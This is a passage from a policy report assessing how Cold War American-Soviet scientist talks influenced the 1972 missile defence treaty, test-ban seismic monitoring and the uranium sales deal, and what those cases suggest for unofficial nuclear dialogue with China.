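Supporters of unofficial talks with China often cite the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists met for decades to discuss nuclear weapons. Some of those meetings changed policy. The clearest case began in 1991, when an American physicist suggested at a workshop that Moscow sell the uranium from its surplus warheads as reactor fuel. The sales lasted twenty years. Scientists also took the argument against missile defence to Moscow before the 1972 treaty that limited it, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. The Soviet record looks better than the record of unofficial talks in general, partly because researchers have chosen to study the successes.

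### The missile defence treaty of 1972

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. Many American scientists thought this was dangerous because a country facing such a defence could build more warheads to overwhelm it, which would speed up the arms race. They also thought missile defences would favour whoever fired first in a crisis, for the same reason Chinese experts later gave for fearing American defences.

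The idea was unfamiliar in Moscow, where the military still planned to strike first if it thought an attack was coming. Soviet experts even misunderstood the term "arms control". The Russian word *kontrol* means inspection, so they thought the Americans wanted inspection without disarmament, according to *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024), a study for the Carter Center, an American non-profit.

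The Pugwash conferences brought the scientists together from 1957, but smaller meetings were more persuasive. Participants at the 1960 conference in Moscow proposed a US-Soviet study group, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side from 1962 to 1975. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) credits the conferences and the Doty group with a major part in reversing the Soviet position on missile defence. *Arms Control Physics* (Von Hippel, 1989) names two Soviet scientists who heard the American case in 1964 and helped win over their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

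Rani examined the case step by step in 2022 and found strong evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who knew him before and after credited the meetings with changing his mind.

Much less is known about what the scientists told Soviet leaders, because historians have few records of the advice. The scientists did have good connections, and the leaders took notice when a prominent Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference in 1967.

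The leaders might also have reached the same decision without the scientists. American officials made the same argument to them directly, as Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, did to the Soviet premier in June 1967. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted an arms control success. If his advisers had told him that the technology would not work, he had little to lose by limiting it. Rani thinks it about equally likely that doubts about the technology settled the matter and that the scientists' argument was crucial. Rani nevertheless treats the case as proof that unofficial talks can have very large effects, but roughly even odds do not prove that.

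The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and from 1974 only one. It stayed in force for thirty years, including the breakdown in relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, until the United States withdrew in 2002, so it counts as a lasting result at level 5. Its direct effect on the arms race was probably small, since the Soviet arsenal kept growing quickly after 1972 and neither country had firm plans for a defence against a full-scale attack. It mattered more as the start of regular arms control between the superpowers.

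### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1963 partial test ban left out underground tests because the superpowers could not agree on how to detect them. American opponents of a complete ban claimed that the Soviet Union could hide explosions in huge caverns, while Moscow suspected that inspectors would be spies. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but President Ronald Reagan declined.

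Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted private scientists to monitor American and Soviet test sites. He wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev early in 1986, but the Soviet Foreign Ministry rejected the idea. A colleague suggested trying the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead.

One of its vice presidents, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, had travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and become a close adviser. In April 1986 von Hippel, an American physicist, joined a delegation that met the Soviet foreign minister. They exchanged polite statements over tea, and von Hippel could not identify anything the meeting achieved. He then went to see Velikhov, who immediately asked whether he had any good ideas, and they arranged a workshop in Moscow for the following month.

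At the workshop, Velikhov consulted his colleagues and the government over a weekend and then signed an agreement with Cochran's organisation. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July. Sagdeev directed the Soviet space research institute at the time.

The scientists set up three stations around the Soviet test site and put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They recorded faster vibrations than earthquake researchers normally study, because small explosions stand out more at those frequencies. In 1979, for example, a Norwegian station had recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at almost the same time. The earthquake dominated the slow vibrations, but the test was obvious in the faster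 ones. Soviet seismologists came to Nevada two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters needed six more years to get a moratorium through the Senate. It became law in October 1992, along with a requirement that the government negotiate a complete ban. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the seismic stations contributed only a little to the end of American testing.

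The project probably had more effect on how Americans saw the Soviet government. It showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitors on Soviet territory. Shortly afterwards, in 1987, the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles under a treaty with inspections. Von Hippel, who helped to organise the project and so is not a neutral judge, thinks it had more political impact than Gorbachev's moratorium. The project counts as a changed practice (level 3 on this report's scale), and Velikhov soon repeated it elsewhere.

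In 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress to a Siberian radar that Washington said violated the missile defence treaty. The visitors concluded that the radar was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. Its location still broke the treaty, as the Soviet government admitted two years later. In July 1989 American and Soviet physicists measured radiation from a nuclear missile aboard a Soviet cruiser, and a detector on a helicopter picked up the missile's neutrons from 70 metres away. American negotiators had refused to discuss limits on such missiles because they thought nobody could tell nuclear ones from conventional ones without intrusive inspections.

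### Bomb uranium for power stations

From 1990 to 1993, Cochran, von Hippel and others held workshops with weapons scientists on what to do with surplus warheads. In October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written a book on the uranium market, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff proposed that the Soviet Union dilute its bomb uranium and sell it as reactor fuel, and he soon published the idea in *The New York Times*.

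The two governments adopted it in 1993. Over the next twenty years, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads and earned roughly $17 billion. The resulting fuel met about half the needs of American nuclear power stations. The agreement was binding and ran to its planned end, so it counts as a lasting result (level 5).

Most claims about unofficial talks rest only on the order of events, but this one has more support. A named author published the idea in a dated newspaper article before either government adopted it, and Mikhailov, who heard it, soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Most of the story comes from von Hippel and colleagues, two of whom organised the workshops, but anyone can check the article. Mikhailov also had a strong motive to act on the idea, because his country was running out of money.

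The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, and their scientists started with joint experiments in basic physics. In 1994 the laboratories began securing nuclear material. They fitted buildings with locks, radiation detectors and systems for tracking uranium and plutonium, and the two governments later extended this work to sites across Russia. Critics objected that American money also helped keep Russian weapons institutes open, but supporters feared that unpaid scientists would sell material or knowledge to other countries.

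This change in practice survived the quarrels over Kosovo in 1999 and Georgia in 2008, so it counts as lasting by this report's test. Russia ended most of the joint work in late 2014, after annexing Crimea, and outsiders cannot check how well it has maintained the equipment. By contrast, the American programme with Chinese weapons laboratories ended after about four years. The Russian institutes had a more urgent problem and needed American money, while the Chinese ones paid their own costs. Both laboratory programmes depended on government approval, so they provide little evidence of what private citizens can achieve.

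### Why a closed state might be easier to influence

The American political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that centralised dictatorship can help foreign scientists influence policy. Few people can reach the leaders, but once the leaders accept an idea, nobody else has the power to stop it. In a democracy, outsiders can approach many more people, but they also have to persuade many more before policy changes.

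Velikhov obtained Soviet approval for the seismic project over a weekend, while supporters of a test moratorium in Congress needed six years to get one.

Evangelista (1995) also compared the Soviet Union before and after 1989, in *The paradox of state strength*. He found that disarmament groups had considerable success in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defence. After 1989 they were freer to promote their ideas but less effective in getting them adopted. He explained to the Canadian peace researcher Metta Spencer that Gorbachev had lost control by then and was under pressure from others, according to her notes of the conversation (Spencer, 1994, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*).

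The uranium deal does not quite fit this pattern, because Neff made his proposal in 1991, when the Soviet state was falling apart. But Mikhailov's ministry controlled the uranium and stood to gain from the sale. A weak government can still act on an outsider's idea if the official in charge supports it.

Others credit American pressure, arguing that Reagan's military spending and his plan for a space-based missile defence forced the Soviet Union to give in. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues against this, and the physician Herbert Abrams found its case powerful in a review of the book (Abrams 2001). The two explanations are partly compatible. Economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to want a cheap answer to Reagan's plan, and Soviet scientists had calculated that decoys and other countermeasures would cost much less than a Soviet copy.

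### Does Evangelista's explanation fit China?

China's leaders can also overrule their own experts quickly. Deng Xiaoping did so in 1986 when he ended atmospheric nuclear tests, and the leadership did so again when it accepted the test ban against the weapons institutes' advice. These decisions fit the second half of Evangelista's explanation, that a centralised state can change course fast. But nobody has shown that foreign scientists persuaded the leaders in either case.

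The first half fits China less well, because it requires an insider who has the leader's confidence and wants to use foreign ideas. Velikhov looked for foreign partners himself and could commit the Soviet Academy within days. Zhu Guangya, who led China's weapons scientists, is the nearest Chinese equivalent, but he needed the Central Military Commission's permission even to start a dialogue. Johnston argues that Chinese officials changed through long contact with foreign colleagues, a slower process that does not require such an insider.

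Evangelista's explanation is also hard to disprove in China's case. If talks fail, its supporters can always say that nobody persuaded the leader. Testing it would require records of what Chinese leaders heard from their advisers, which are even harder to obtain than the Soviet ones.

In 1996, Kubbig saw striking parallels between China's relations with the United States and Soviet-American relations in the early 1960s. He thought China's Foreign Ministry would be the best partner for scientists who wanted more cooperation. This was good advice, since the ministry won the argument over the test ban that year. But he warned that differences in values and foreign policy would make common interests hard to find.

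Chinese specialists often object, as they did in the nuclear strategy talks, that trust has to come before practical agreements. One scholar Witherspoon and colleagues interviewed compared this to banking. Western banks lend against a borrower's assets and rely on the courts, while traditional Chinese private banks lent to people with good reputations. On this view, Washington should first show by its conduct that it means no harm, and technical measures can follow.

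Culture is probably not the main obstacle, though it may explain some failed conversations. China has signed military confidence-building agreements with India, which it fought in 1962 and still distrusts. Its reluctance to reveal its nuclear forces to the United States stems more from being the weaker power.

### From the meeting room to the government

Evangelista studied the route to a single leader, but ideas can also spread more gradually. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), published by the American research organisation RAND, covers unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia. She describes three stages, which may overlap:

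- **Socialisation:** a small group of influential people learns new terms and ways of thinking about security.
- **Filtering:** the ideas spread to parliaments, the press, universities and other groups.
- **Policy adjustment:** governments change a military doctrine or reach an agreement.

Many talks only help participants get to know each other and each other's ideas. About 750 people, including around 200 from the military, took part in unofficial meetings on the Middle East during the 1990s. Some later used terms from the talks in speeches, and ideas from the talks influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. But most people in the region never heard of these ideas or disliked them, and participants were often afraid to defend them in public.

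Unofficial talks went further in South Asia than in the Middle East. Experts at unofficial meetings discussed giving advance notice of missile tests before India and Pakistan officially adopted the practice. Kaye thinks public opinion helped, because Indians and Pakistanis were more willing to accept reconciliation than people in the Middle East. Even so, she found that unofficial talks on regional security rarely led to dramatic policy changes, and some participants went home with a worse opinion of their adversary.

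These three stages are a useful description, but they do not show whether a government would have acted without the talks. India and Pakistan, for example, both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had obvious reasons of their own to avoid mistaking a missile test for an attack.

### Why the successes are hard to verify

The Dartmouth Conference, a series of talks between prominent American and Soviet citizens, illustrates the problem. It began in 1960 and has held about 145 meetings. Witherspoon and colleagues call it a "gold standard", but they rely heavily on a history published by the conference's main American funder and on an interview with its former director.

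The director said that participants who met during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggested withdrawing American missiles from Turkey, and that their message reached President Kennedy's office through the Vatican. He thought it gave Kennedy a "nudge". But Kennedy and his advisers had already discussed those missiles, and during the crisis the columnist Walter Lippmann publicly proposed trading them for the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The conference may have helped, but Kennedy did not need it to think of the idea.

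The claim that the conference helped with the 1963 partial test ban is stronger. The conference's founder, the journalist Norman Cousins, met Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at Kennedy's request to clear up a misunderstanding about inspections. Khrushchev complained that the Americans had raised the number of inspections they wanted from three to six, but agreed to start again. Kennedy chose Cousins partly because of Cousins's contacts from the conference. However, most of the details come from Cousins himself.

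*Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of Pugwash meetings and the complexity of the organisation among the obstacles to historical research. Organisers also have little reason to write up a series of talks that failed, so the published cases probably make unofficial talks look more effective than they are.

Studies of unofficial talks have no control group, because nobody can assign some rival countries to hold talks and others not to. In a note to *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista described a plan to address this by comparing Soviet decisions that foreign activists had tried to influence with decisions they had not. This is better than studying one success, but activists may choose the issues on which they expect to win.

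A doctoral researcher raised a similar objection to Rani's study, which chose Pugwash because it looked like a big success. Rani replied that a few big successes may produce most of the benefit from such talks, so a donor needs to know how large those successes can be. That is reasonable, but the donor also needs to know how many series of talks fail for each one that succeeds, which nobody has counted.

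### What sceptics say

The Soviet cases only partly support sceptics who believe that unofficial talks result from good relations rather than cause them. American scientists visited Velikhov's committee in November 1983, when relations were terrible and their own organisation was taking part in a partial boycott of Soviet science. These contacts were in place when Gorbachev came to power in 1985, but they had produced little before then. Kaye found a similar problem in other regions, where unofficial talks were hardest to hold when people most needed them.

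Another objection is that the weaker country learns more. Soviet experts did learn from the Americans. Andrei Kokoshin, later a deputy defence minister, said of American ideas about arms control that "we borrowed some of them". But the Americans wanted them to borrow these ideas, and information also went the other way. Soviet physicists, for example, disclosed that they had flown their neutron detector over American warships.

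The objection is more serious when the talks cover how to build something. Hecker replies that critics underestimate what China can do without foreign help. He thinks the Chinese bomb programme succeeded partly because Moscow withdrew its assistance in the late 1950s, which forced Chinese scientists to rely on themselves. That is a good reason not to blame every Chinese advance on foreigners, but it does not show that foreign knowledge is harmless. Choosing the subject carefully is a better safeguard, as the contrast between the rocket investigations and DNA screening showed.

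Sceptics also worry that governments will use unofficial talks as a substitute for official ones, as the Americans came to believe China was doing. Unofficial talks did not replace official ones before the 1972 treaty, because official negotiators met regularly and private scientists could not have settled the terms. The seismic project did replace work that governments might have done, but Reagan had already refused to do it. Substitution does harm only if a government would otherwise have negotiated. Witherspoon and colleagues therefore recommend holding nuclear dialogues with China whether or not Beijing agrees to official talks.

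### The proposed conditions for success

Researchers and participants have proposed many conditions for success. The table compares the main ones with the Soviet and Russian cases.

| Condition | Proposed by | Soviet and Russian experience |
|---|---|---|
| Participants can reach those who decide | Rani; Witherspoon and colleagues | Velikhov could reach Gorbachev, and Neff could reach a deputy minister |
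| The idea comes at the right moment | Rani; Kubbig | Brezhnev wanted an agreement; Moscow needed money in 1991 |
| The same people meet often and trust each other | Rani; Kubbig | Important for missile defence, less so for Neff's proposal |
| The two sides identify a common interest | Kubbig | Both feared the theft of Russian bomb material |
| Meetings continue during crises | Witherspoon and colleagues | The Dartmouth Conference did this, with uncertain effects |
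| Private donors pay | Witherspoon and colleagues | True of the seismic project's American side, but governments paid for the laboratory programme |
| Participants adapt the ideas to their own country | RAND | Soviet scientists made their own studies of missile defence |
| Organisers arrange visits and demonstrations | von Hippel and colleagues | The seismic stations attracted more attention than papers did |

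Some of these conditions conflict. People close to a leader are rarely free to say what they like, and a government that takes a dialogue seriously may want to control it. After a dispute over the Middle East in 1977, Soviet leaders refused for seven years to let one of the Dartmouth Conference's working groups meet without direct official supervision.

The list also comes mostly from successes, so it should be checked against failures. Velikhov's committee tried to persuade Americans to give up Reagan's missile defence plan. It had expert members, American friends and access to scientists on every side of the argument, yet von Hippel judged its direct effect on the American debate "negligible". Reagan wanted the defence, and the scientists' meetings did not change his mind.

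A good technical solution can go unused for the same reason. American and Soviet scientists studying how to verify disarmament worked out how to estimate a reactor's past plutonium production from trace elements in its graphite. An American government laboratory confirmed the method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.
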